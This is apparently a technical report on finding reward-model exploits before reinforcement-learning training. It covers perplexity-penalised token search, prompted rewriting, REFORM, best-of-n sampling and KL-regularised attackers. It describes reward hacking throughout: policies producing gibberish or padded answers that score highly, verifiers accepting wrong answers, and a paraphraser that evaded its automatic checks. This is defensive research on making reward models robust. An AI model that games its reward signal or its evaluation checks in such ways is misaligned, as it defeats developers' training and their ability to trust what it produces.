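# Restricting the search for reward exploits to fluent, policy-like outputs

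## Reward models, exploits and the problem of implausible findings

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores a language model's responses. Developers use these scores to train the language model, adjusting it so that highly rated responses become more common. The scores only approximate quality, so some responses receive high scores they do not deserve. Developers can search for such responses automatically before training. A search over all possible text often returns gibberish that no trained model would write, so researchers restrict the search to text that a language model rates as probable. Researchers do not yet know how well this restricted search predicts the faults that training will exploit, or which faults the restriction hides.

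### From human comparisons to a training signal

The usual recipe starts from comparisons, because people find it hard to give consistent absolute grades. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, built a system for summarising Reddit posts in this way. They showed hired labellers two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and gathered about 65,000 such judgements. They then fitted a model $r$ that takes a post $x$ and a summary $y$ and returns a single number. Fitting means minimising

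$$\text{loss} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the summary the labeller preferred, $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If the preferred summary scores one point higher, the model gives the labeller's choice a probability of 73% and the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the probability is 27% and the loss is 1.31. Only differences between scores matter, so a score has no meaning on its own.

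The second stage trains the policy, which is the language model treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy starts as a copy of an existing model, and developers measure its drift from that starting version, called the reference policy. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises or lowers the probability of similar responses. Many recent projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then makes responses with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

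Instead of deriving the scorer from human comparisons, some developers use a second language model as a judge, and others use a verifier, such as a program that checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats all of these as imperfect stand-ins for what developers want. This report counts a judge or verifier as a reward model when it supplies the training signal.

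### Why training drifts towards the errors

The gold reward is the measure of true quality that the reward model approximates. It is usually careful human judgement, which is too expensive to collect at every step. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with it, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the score from the smaller model kept rising.

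Part of the explanation is plain selection. Suppose that every score is the sum of true quality and an independent error. Picking the highest scores then picks for both. When both are normally distributed, a response that scores $s$ points above average is better than average by only

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}$$

points of gold reward. With equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average 2 points better. Selection of this kind makes progress slower than it looks, but the gold reward would still rise. The fall that Gao and colleagues measured needs something more, such as errors that are larger or more lopsided in some places than in others. Wang and colleagues point to thin data: strong optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training set, where the score stops tracking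 quality.

Stiennon and colleagues saw the same curve when human labellers judged quality. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but under heavy optimisation the reward model's predictions became anti-correlated with human preferences. The most heavily optimised policy summarised posts about gymnastics, flatmates and broken fridges in the same misspelt style, full of question marks and often ending in "pls halp". The summaries still gave the rough gist of each post.

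A response, or a pattern of responses, is an exploit if the reward model scores it highly and the gold reward scores it badly. Researchers set different thresholds for the two scores. The stricter of two tests in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) requires an exploit to score above the reference policy's average on the reward model and more than 1.96 standard deviations below that policy's average on the gold reward. For verifiers that only accept or reject answers, an exploit can be defined more simply as a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, which Ray (2026) calls a silent false positive in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*.

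In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) give a formal reason to doubt that anyone can build a reward model with no exploits. They call a proxy unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. That set includes a vast number of policies that no training run would come near, so developers need to know which exploits training could plausibly reach.

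### Searching before training

Training a policy to find a reward model's exploits is slow. Reinforcement learning on the larger summarisation model took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days. Bukharin and colleagues note that training a policy and waiting for it to go wrong, the established test of a reward model's robustness, also depends on expensive human evaluation and can miss small degradations. A search needs only candidate responses and access to their scores. Ray planted bugs in small verifiers and sampled from a fixed pool of answer templates; in 94 of 100 trials on mathematics, two queries were enough to hit an exploit. The templates were written with such bugs in mind, so the figure overstates how easily a search would usually succeed, but it does show how few queries a search can need. A developer can then add the missing check to a verifier, or add the exploits to a reward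 model's training data as rejected responses.

Implausible findings arise when the search can choose any tokens, the words and word fragments from which language models build text. GPT-2, the language model that Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In one of their tasks it wrote continuations 24 tokens long, which allows about $10^{113}$ different strings. Nearly all of them are unlike anything a labeller compared, so no data determines their scores. Most of these strings score badly, as Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) found in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, where random tokens scored far below good answers but optimised gibberish scored far above them. An optimiser uses the scores to find the rare exceptions, and a space this large contains many. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026),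 in *Reward Under Attack*, therefore use free token search to establish a worst case and test separately what a trained policy does.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) noted in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* that an agent can give the reward model only inputs that it brings about through its own behaviour, whereas the makers of adversarial examples can usually choose any input. For a language model, this means that training can reinforce a pattern only if the policy samples it and the reward model rewards it, as Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) put it in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. Each of their training runs drew 76,800 responses, so a string to which the policy gives a probability of one in a trillion will almost certainly not be among them, whatever its reward would have been.

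Experiments with verifier errors support this. According to the synthesis *Checking the Checkers* (2026), when a verifier wrongly rewarded the word "python", the share of problems solved at the first attempt fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. An error tied to the opening word "Certainly" did less harm, and training levelled off at 64.3%. The policy never exploited an error that occurred only half the time.

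But each training update changes what the policy writes next, so the policy can gradually reach strings that were extremely improbable at the start, as long as the steps in between also earn reward. When Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive text without limiting its drift from the starting policy, it produced gibberish such as "These These These sound flowed instantly", and the sentiment classifier that served as the reward rated its output 99.97% positive. A policy has far less opportunity to reach such text if training stops early or holds it near its starting point.

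### Perplexity and KL divergence

Restricting a search to plausible text requires a measure of plausibility, and researchers mostly use two. Perplexity applies to a single text. For a text of $T$ tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and a language model $p$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)$$

Low perplexity means the text is predictable. If four tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the product of the probabilities is 1/64 and the perplexity is $64^{1/4}$, or about 2.8, as if the model had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. Replacing the last token with one that has a probability of 0.0001 raises the perplexity to 20.

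KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares two policies. It is the average log-ratio of the probabilities they give to responses $y$ sampled from the first:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Divergence from the reference policy grows large when training moves probability onto outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. If the reference policy answers a question with a worked solution 90% of the time and a bare number 10% of the time, and the trained policy gives each half the time, the divergence is $0.5\log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.1)$, or about 0.51 in natural-log units. If the reference policy had given a bare number only once in a thousand responses, the same even split would give a divergence of 2.76.

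Developers turn the measure into a penalty by subtracting $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward, where $\beta$ sets the strength. In the first version of the example, with $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for a bare number is 0.16 points. Implementations usually spread the penalty over the tokens of a response and add the reward model's score at the end, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to stop the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its output close to what the reward model had seen in training. Ziegler and colleagues relied on it to keep the text coherent, because their labellers judged only style.

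The penalty and the search for exploits have separate origins. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, proposed but did not implement "adversarial reward functions", in which the reward function would be an agent that looked for situations the trained system rated highly and a human would rate poorly. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained networks to compose melodies and design drug-like molecules. They did not fully trust their hand-written rewards, so they kept a fixed copy of the network that had learned from real data and penalised divergence from it. Ziegler and colleagues applied this penalty to GPT-2, and Stiennon and colleagues used it for summarisation with much larger models. The same penalty can also constrain an attacker, meaning any search procedure or trained model that looks for exploits.

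### Fluent and policy-like text

Text is fluent if a general language model gives it a high probability. It is policy-like if the policy that developers are about to train gives it a high probability, which is a stricter condition. For example, a policy might answer school mathematics questions with a few lines of algebra and a boxed result. A well-written essay on the history of the problem that ends by assuring the reader the answer is correct is fluent, but this policy might not write one in a million attempts. If the judge accepts such essays, a search restricted only by fluency will report an exploit that the policy will probably never produce during training. A short derivation with a wrong sign in the third line is both fluent and policy-like, and the policy may produce it early in training.

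In real systems too, an exploit can be ordinary English that the policy rarely produces. Lyu and colleagues tested a judge that accepted the bare words "Thought process:" as a correct answer on 61% of problems. The phrase was one of 14 known exploit patterns on their list, but before training, only 19 of 174,760 responses from their starting policy matched any of the 14. When they trained that policy, it exploited none of the patterns within 300 steps.

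### Precision, recall and timing

Searches can be compared on precision, recall and timing. Precision is the share of the exploits found by a search that later appear in training. Recall is the share of the exploits that appear in training that the search had already found. Timing is whether the search also predicts when in training an exploit will take hold.

All three need a rule for what counts as the same exploit, because exact strings seldom recur, and a rule for when an exploit has emerged in training. Lyu and colleagues sort responses into families. They count a family as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted answers has risen by at least five percentage points at two consecutive checks, and they date the onset to the first of those checks. Before some runs, they also recorded the range of steps in which they expected the onset, so that their predictions about timing could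 be tested.

Restricting the search can raise precision but lower recall. Suppose an unrestricted search returns 40 patterns, and the policy exploits 5 patterns during training, 4 of which were on the list. Precision is 10% and recall is 80%. If a perplexity limit cuts the list to 6 patterns, 3 of which the policy exploits, precision rises to 50% and recall drops to 60%. The lost pattern is likely to be one that looked improbable at the start of training and that the policy reached gradually. For example, a filter based on the original summariser's habits would probably have rejected the "pls halp" summaries.

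How much low precision or low recall matters depends on what the developer does with the list of findings. For a developer who means to repair every fault, low precision wastes hours of review, and low recall leaves faults that can spoil a training run. Both figures also depend on the training run as well as the search. A policy trained for longer, or without the KL penalty, may exploit patterns it would otherwise have left alone, which changes the precision and recall of the same list.

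## Perplexity penalties and language-model generators

Developers can restrict a search for reward exploits to fluent text in two ways. They can let the search try any tokens and penalize improbable ones, or they can have a language model write every candidate so that the text is already fluent. Both methods rely on the probabilities of a language model, which is often not the one the developers are about to train.

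### A token search with a fluency term

For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ of $T$ tokens, a penalised search maximises

$$J_\lambda(y) = r(x,y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(-\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $p$ is the language model that supplies the probabilities and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The averaged term, the negative log-likelihood per token, is the logarithm of the perplexity. A text with a perplexity of 20 therefore loses about $3\lambda$ points, and one with a perplexity of 400 loses about $6\lambda$.

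In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) used a search of this kind to find short texts that strongly activate a chosen neuron in the language model Pythia-12B, or that make it predict a chosen next word. A reward model's score can replace the activation as the search target, as long as the searcher can compute gradients through the reward model and it divides text into the same tokens as the language model.

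The main obstacle is that tokens are discrete. An optimiser can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it cannot make one word slightly more like another. The usual way round this is to write each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary. The model's first operation on that list is a multiplication, so one backward pass gives an estimate, for every position and every token in the vocabulary, of how much a swap would change the objective. The search by Thompson and colleagues then runs as follows:

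1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, each paired with a different weight $\lambda$.
2. For each text, compute the estimates and keep the 512 most promising tokens at each position.
3. Make 32 variants of each text, each with one token swapped for a promising one.
4. Compute the true objective for all 256 variants and keep the best one for each weight.
5. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in all. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts but one, because the search tends to get stuck.

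With one text and no penalty, this reduces to an earlier method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient.

The estimates in step 2 are rough. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, checked them on the language model Gemma 2 2B and found that helpful swaps were spread almost evenly over the ranking, although the largest gains clustered near the top. The result of a search therefore depends a good deal on luck. When Thompson and colleagues searched 60 times for texts that activate one neuron, changing only the random start, the highest activation each search found ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. Among texts with a perplexity below about 150, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A single penalised search that finds no fluent exploit is thus weak evidence that none exists.

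### Choosing the weight

Suppose a search has two candidates left. A is gibberish with a reward of 9 and an average negative log-likelihood of 8, a perplexity of about 3,000. B is a readable wrong answer with a reward of 5 and an average negative log-likelihood of 3, a perplexity of about 20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, A scores $9 - 4 = 5$ and B scores $5 - 1.5 = 3.5$, so the search returns A. With $\lambda = 1$, A scores $9 - 8 = 1$ and B scores $5 - 3 = 2$, so it returns B. The ranking flips at $\lambda = 0.8$, which is the difference in reward (4) divided by the difference in average negative log-likelihood (5).

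No single weight suits every reward model, because the scores have no fixed scale. If a developer doubled every score, the flip would move to $\lambda = 1.6$.

Thompson and colleagues had no reliable rule for choosing the weight in advance, so they ran eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10. The search then returns texts that strike different balances between fluency and score. These are some of the texts it found when the target next word was "dog". A positive score means that Pythia-12B gave "dog" a higher probability than any other word.

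| Score | Perplexity | Text |
|---|---|---|
| −1.58 | 72 | animaux can range from those that can quickly startle a |
| 1.13 | 94 | animaux can range from those that can quickly rile your |
| 3.24 | 208 | canine not running is shown by 1. >The |
| 4.62 | 18,840 | `canine reading Bh triv ('/ de\> The` |

They set a perplexity limit by measuring 12-token pieces of ordinary text. The average negative log-likelihood was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1, so they treated anything below 6 (a perplexity of about 400) as normal. The third text in the table is well below that limit, though few readers would call it fluent.

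### Penalties and hard filters

A developer can also use such a cutoff as a hard filter, which discards every candidate above it. Unlike a penalty, a filter cannot be outweighed by an extreme reward. Under the penalty with $\lambda = 1$, a gibberish candidate as improbable as A but with a reward of 30 scores 22 and beats B, whereas a filter set at 6 removes it. However, a filter treats all passing texts alike, so if rewards rise as fluency falls, the search will end just under the cutoff. A filter also cannot guide a search that starts from random tokens, because nearly every early candidate fails.

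Some researchers combine a perplexity penalty with a threshold. Thompson and colleagues searched with a penalty, then selected the strongest texts with a perplexity below 100. Cardoso and colleagues penalise only the amount by which a text's perplexity exceeds a threshold, and they increase the penalty's weight gradually so that the search is almost unconstrained in the early rounds.

Penalties and filters of this kind share a weakness because both average over tokens. For example, a 100-token response might have 95 tokens with a negative log-likelihood of 2 each and five, which carry the exploit, with 12 each. The average is 2.5, a perplexity of about 12, so the response passes easily. But the probability that the language model writes those five tokens at that point is $e^{-60}$, or about one in $10^{26}$. The other 95 tokens matter much less because many different wordings would work equally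 well, whereas the exploit needs those five. Whether training will find an exploit depends on the probability of the exploit itself, not on the average that perplexity measures.

### What fluency costs the search

A fluency penalty makes the search less effective at its original objective. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took 100 ordinary instructions, sampled 100 responses to each from the chat model Vicuna-7B, and searched for a different prompt that would make those responses as probable as possible. The prompts they found were mostly garbled, yet reproduced the effect of the original better than GPT-4's suggested paraphrases did. Adding a fluency penalty made the prompts more readable, but the search without the penalty came closer to the original's effect on 70% of the instructions. Part of that gap may be noise, because the two searches often began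 from different GPT-4 suggestions.

Even then, the penalised prompts were readable only in comparison with the unpenalised ones. For "How can cities become more eco-friendly?", the search returned "WHERE6 cantre cityzystitz divent more eco GreeZcaptx". Melamed and colleagues also tried banning the tokens that did not occur in a body of English text, about 15,000 of the model's 32,000. This removed the stray foreign characters without worsening the match. The penalty therefore seems to worsen the match by limiting how tokens combine, not which tokens the search may use.

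Cardoso and colleagues found a similar drawback and less benefit. They tried four penalty weights between 0.3 and 9, and the higher ones led to weaker activations across the whole test set. Three raters judged how clearly the texts revealed what the model was responding to, and texts found with a weight of 1 did no better than texts found with no penalty. Both studies optimised prompts and activations, so they bear only indirectly on reward models. Still, they suggest that a developer who adds a fluency penalty should expect to lose some high-scoring findings and check whether the remaining ones are more meaningful.

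### How a search games the fluency term

The fluency term is also an imperfect measure, and a search that optimises against it will find its errors. The best-known error concerns repetition. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) points out that if a token has already appeared 20 times in a row, a language model may well predict 20 more, so the perplexity is low even though the text is poor. Suppose three odd tokens have a negative log-likelihood of 5 each, which gives a perplexity of 148. If the search repeats the sequence three more times, and each repeated token has a negative log-likelihood of only 0.2, the average over all 12 tokens falls to 1.4 and the perplexity to about 4.

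Several groups have found perplexity unreliable as a measure of text quality. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, found that repeated passages lower perplexity without improving the text, that short texts tend to have higher perplexity than long ones, and that punctuation can change perplexity considerably. In a handful of samples discussed in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a string of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities and a well-formed sentence had the highest, partly because it used the word "carrot" to describe a sound. Text optimised directly for low perplexity, as in *FLRT* (2024), can look nonsensical to human readers.

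A lower limit on perplexity would catch some of these texts. By Thompson and colleagues' figures, ordinary 12-token passages mostly have perplexities between about 4.5 and 365, and the repeated phrase in the example falls just outside that range. But language models sometimes get stuck in loops during ordinary generation. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports such loops, also with surprisingly low perplexity. If a reward model scores repetition highly, a filter that removes every loop could hide an exploit that the policy can reach.

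A developer can add further automatic checks, but each of them becomes another target. Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues (2024), in *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, trained a paraphrasing model by reinforcement learning to reword sentences so that a sentiment classifier changed its verdict. The true sentiment was supposed to stay the same. A paraphrase earned no reward at all unless it passed three checks, each scored by a separate model:

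- the probability that it contradicted the original had to be below 0.2
- its similarity in meaning had to be at least 0.8
- the probability that it was an acceptable sentence had to be at least 0.5.

A KL penalty also held the paraphraser near its starting point.

The paraphraser still learned to produce very short sentences, and to soften a verdict by adding "however" or "nonetheless" at the start or end. Roth and colleagues added rules to ban both. During training, it also padded a film review with "and and and", inserted a phone number, wrote ungrammatical text, and changed "fails to hit the entertainment bull's-eye" into a claim that the film had hit it. Some of these outputs failed the checks and others passed.

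On a set of financial news sentences, the best version of the trained paraphraser fooled the classifier on 88% of the originals while passing every check, compared with 11% before training. But in a small human check, only 59% of the sampled paraphrases kept the original's true label. The rest had changed in meaning, so the classifier's new label may well have been correct. Similarly, in a search against a reward model, if the automatic checks are wrong about what a response means, a high-scoring response may deserve its score, and only the gold reward can determine whether it is an exploit.

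### Prompted rewriting

Researchers can avoid most gibberish by asking a language model to write the candidates. In the simplest version, they choose a feature they suspect the reward model favours and ask for pairs of responses that differ only in that feature. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to answer 1,000 prompts twice, once with the keyword "AI" and once without. The paper's reward model gave the higher score to the version with the keyword in 76.9% of pairs. Several reward models from other developers more often gave the higher score to the version without it, so a bias found in one reward model may not exist in another.

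Paired rewrites can also serve as training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes using 750 to 1,000 such pairs per bias to repair reward models that favoured length, heavy structure or jargon.

This approach tests only the features that someone has thought of. *RewardExplainer* (2026) expanded the set of features by having a model propose explanations for a reward model's scores on 50 pairs of responses, then keeping those that held up when the responses were altered accordingly. This left six likely sources of reward hacking, including needless elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and numerical statements of uncertainty. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from these explanations improved their results on two tests of bias.

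Rewritten responses are fluent, but they follow the distribution of the model that writes them, given the instructions it received. GPT-4.1-mini put "AI" into half of its answers because researchers told it to. The 76.9% figure therefore describes how the reward model treats the keyword, not how often a particular policy would use it. A developer can easily estimate that frequency by counting the feature in a few thousand of the policy's own responses.

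### Reward-guided decoding and REFORM

In reward-guided decoding, a language model proposes several possible next tokens and the reward model helps choose among them. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) uses this to find a reward model's mistakes without deciding beforehand what they might be. Its method, REFORM, looks for both good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high.

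To find good responses with low scores, they start from a policy trained on the human preferences, so that whatever it writes is likely to be good. At each step they take its five most probable next tokens and choose the one that gives the unfinished response a low reward, with an extra term that favours probable tokens and keeps the text coherent. To find bad responses with high scores, which are the exploits a developer worries about during training, they need a policy that writes bad responses by habit. They obtain one by training on the same preference data with the labels swapped. At position $i$ they then choose

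$$y_i = \arg\max_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k}\Big[\, r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi^{-}(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \Big]$$

where $\pi^{-}$ is the policy with swapped preferences, $y_{<i}$ is the text so far, $v$ is a candidate token and $\alpha$ sets the weight on fluency. The limit of $k$ tokens works as a hard filter and $\alpha$ as a penalty. Because the filter applies at every position, a response cannot hide a few wildly improbable tokens in otherwise ordinary text, as it can when a search looks only at the average. A remaining weakness is that the reward model scores unfinished responses although its training data contained only whole ones, an approximation that Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge is imperfect in theory but that had worked in earlier research.

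REFORM was tested on two preference datasets about harmful requests, Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless data and PKU BeaverTails, mainly with reward models built on Mistral 7B. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the good responses were still good and the bad ones still bad. REFORM was better at finding good responses with low scores than random edits or prompting a language model to vary chosen attributes. One response it found was a refusal to help with a cyberattack, written in erratic capitals with several misspellings ("CybeaR AttaCK"). The reward model gave this refusal −1.21 and gave a response that complied with the request 2.08. Few policies would write such a refusal, so even a limit of five tokens at each step does not guarantee natural text.

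REFORM had no clear advantage over the simpler methods at finding bad responses that the reward model scored highly, and it missed many of them. Pathmanathan and Huang noticed that it found more when they raised $k$ from 5 to 10 or above, but the text became harder to read, so they stayed with 5 to keep meaningless responses out of the training data. This is direct evidence that a fluency restriction makes a search miss some of a reward model's errors. Pathmanathan and Huang did not train a policy to test whether it would ever have exploited the missed errors.

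To retrain the reward model, they selected the 5% of training pairs that it ranked most confidently, generated a good and a bad variant for each, and kept the variants that reversed the ranking. They added these to the original data, labeled with the correct preference, and trained a new reward model from scratch. This increased the Anthropic training set from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. RRM, a rival method that recombines existing responses into new pairs, used 340,296.

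When another language model made the test responses wordier, repeated or misspelt harmful phrases, or capitalised harmful words, the new reward models were on average more robust than ordinary ones or those trained with RRM. The gain was inconsistent only for capitalisation. Accuracy on unaltered test pairs fell slightly, from 63.3% to 62.7% on the Anthropic data and from 68.8% to 67.0% on BeaverTails. When Pathmanathan and Huang fine-tuned the existing BeaverTails reward model on the new examples instead of training a new one from scratch, accuracy dropped to about 52%, barely better than guessing.

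They also used the repaired reward model to train policies and to select among sampled responses. Gemini rated the resulting responses as slightly less harmful than those obtained with the original reward model, and they were about as readable. Diversity changed little, with small losses on some measures. These results are encouraging, but they do not show that REFORM had found the errors that training would otherwise have exploited, because the extra examples might have made the reward model more accurate in general.

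REFORM's exploits may not closely match those that arise in training, because they come from a policy with swapped preferences, and the policy that developers mean to train has very different habits. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that their repaired reward model does not lead to strange text because training keeps a policy close to its starting point. If the policy does not write such text to begin with, the reward cannot guide it there. By the same reasoning, many of REFORM's exploits may never appear in training, though this argument is weaker for long training runs.

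A developer could run the same decoding on the policy that is about to be trained. The candidates would then be much closer to what that policy writes, although the reward model's influence at every token would still move them away from its usual responses. But a well-behaved policy provides few bad tokens to choose from, which is the problem the swapped preferences are meant to solve.

### Best-of-n sampling

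The policy itself is the generator that stays closest to the policy's own outputs. In best-of-n sampling, developers draw $n$ responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score. They can then compare the winners with the gold reward to find responses that scored well but should not have. Because the policy wrote every winner, the search needs no separate fluency term. However, selection favours unusual responses more strongly as $n$ grows, and this shift can be expressed theoretically as a KL divergence from the policy.

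Best-of-n finds only what the policy already writes reasonably often. If a pattern occurs in a fraction $q$ of responses, the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ samples is $1-(1-q)^n$. A pattern that occurs once in 1,000 responses has a 1.6% chance of appearing in 16 samples, the number Pathmanathan and Huang used when selecting responses, and a 63% chance of appearing in 1,000. A pattern that occurs once in 50,000 responses has only a 2% chance of appearing in 1,000 samples.

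A training run has many more chances to produce the same pattern. Over the 76,800 responses in one of Lyu and colleagues' runs, it would appear once or twice on average even without any reward, and a high score would then make it more common. Drawing more samples from the starting policy cannot reproduce that feedback, which requires a generator that changes in response to the scores, such as the trained attacker of Bukharin and colleagues.

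## KL-regularised attackers and what theory says they reach

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train an attacker that changes what it generates in response to the scores. They copy the policy, train the copy to score highly on the reward model, and penalise its KL divergence from the original. Whatever the copy learns to write is a candidate exploit. The planned training run often has the same kind of objective, so this attacker should predict the run better than a search for merely fluent text. A formula gives the policy that the attacker would reach with perfect training, but real training can produce a quite different policy.

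### The objective and its optimum

For a prompt $x$, the attacker $\pi$ maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, is the price of one unit of divergence in points of reward. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the standard derivation of the best policy. Treat the probability $\pi(y)$ of each response as a variable, and add a multiplier $\mu$ for the constraint that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

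$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \mu = 0$$

so $\log \pi(y)$ equals $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(x,y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every response. Exponentiating gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The KL-regularised optimum multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. One extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$.

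Substituting this back into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. Maximising the objective therefore means minimising the divergence from $\pi^*$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets $\pi^*$ as a Bayesian posterior, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. It also notes that a trained network can only approximate $\pi^*$, which it may not be able to represent exactly.

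### Three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses: an ordinary answer with probability 0.9 and reward 1, a padded and flattering answer with probability 0.1 and reward 3, and a gibberish string with probability $10^{-40}$ and reward 40. The formula gives these optimal policies:

| $\beta$ | Ordinary | Padded | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.9% | 45.1% | $5 \times 10^{-22}$% |
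| 0.5 | 14.2% | 85.8% | 0.00001% |
| 0.41 | 2.6% | 38.1% | 59.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.4% | 6.3% | 93.3% |

At $\beta = 1$, the gibberish has a weight of $10^{-40} \times e^{40}$, or about $2 \times 10^{-23}$, compared with 2.0 for the padded answer. It overtakes the padded answer when $\beta$ falls below the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is $37/89.8$, or about 0.41. The optimal attacker would almost never write the gibberish at $\beta = 0.5$, but would write little else at $\beta = 0.4$.

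### Why training would not find the gibberish

The formula accounts for every possible response, but training can reinforce only those the attacker samples. In a run of 76,800 responses, like those of Lyu and colleagues, a string with a probability of $10^{-40}$ would appear about $8 \times 10^{-36}$ times on average, and no feasible number of samples would be likely to include it. At $\beta = 0.4$ the attacker would therefore learn to write the padded answer and keep writing it, although the optimal policy would write gibberish 93% of the time.

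Training can reach a string even when its initial probability is very low. Suppose that the policy adds an exclamation mark with probability 1/100, and another with probability 1/100 after each one. Twenty marks in a row then also have a probability of $10^{-40}$. But if the reward model gives two points for every mark, training can reach this string in stages. One response in 100 contains the first mark, so training soon makes it common. Then one response in 100 contains a second, and so on. The final string has the same reward, probability and KL penalty as the gibberish, so the formula treats the two alike. They differ only in whether the intermediate steps also earn reward.

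A token search like those in the last section does not have this difficulty. An attacker that always writes the same string $y$ has a KL divergence of $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so its objective becomes $r(y) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. This is a fluency penalty on the total log-probability, with the policy itself as the language model. At $\beta = 0.4$, the gibberish scores $40 - 36.8 = 3.2$ and the padded answer scores $3 - 0.9 = 2.1$. Even with the same penalty as training, a search that can change tokens freely could jump straight to the gibberish and report an exploit that training would never reach.

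Trained attackers also tend to settle on a few outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments with eight small models that choose each token from the previous one alone. With a reward for valid outputs and $\beta = 0.02$, the trained policies wrote valid outputs 99.6% of the time but lost most of their variety. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average distance from the intended distribution was 0.70, although a model of the same kind could have reached 0.36.

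Part of the reason is that this form of KL divergence penalises a policy for writing what the reference policy rarely writes, but barely penalises it for dropping other good responses. According to *ARMOR* (2026), a policy can therefore collapse onto "shortcut" patterns with little penalty, as long as the reference policy already produces them. In the three-response example, always writing the padded answer gives a KL divergence of only 2.3 nats.

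*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a KL-regularised generator against models that score each step of a solution. It argues that such a collapse is impossible because the optimum gives every response a non-zero probability. That is true, but the probability can be negligible. At $\beta = 0.2$, the optimal probability of the ordinary answer in the example is about $2 \times 10^{-45}$. A developer who trains a single attacker should expect it to repeat one or two exploits, and will probably need several attackers to find the rest.

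### Best-of-n as a bounded attacker

Best-of-$n$ sampling from the reference policy also trades reward against divergence, but without any training. Its divergence from the reference policy is at most

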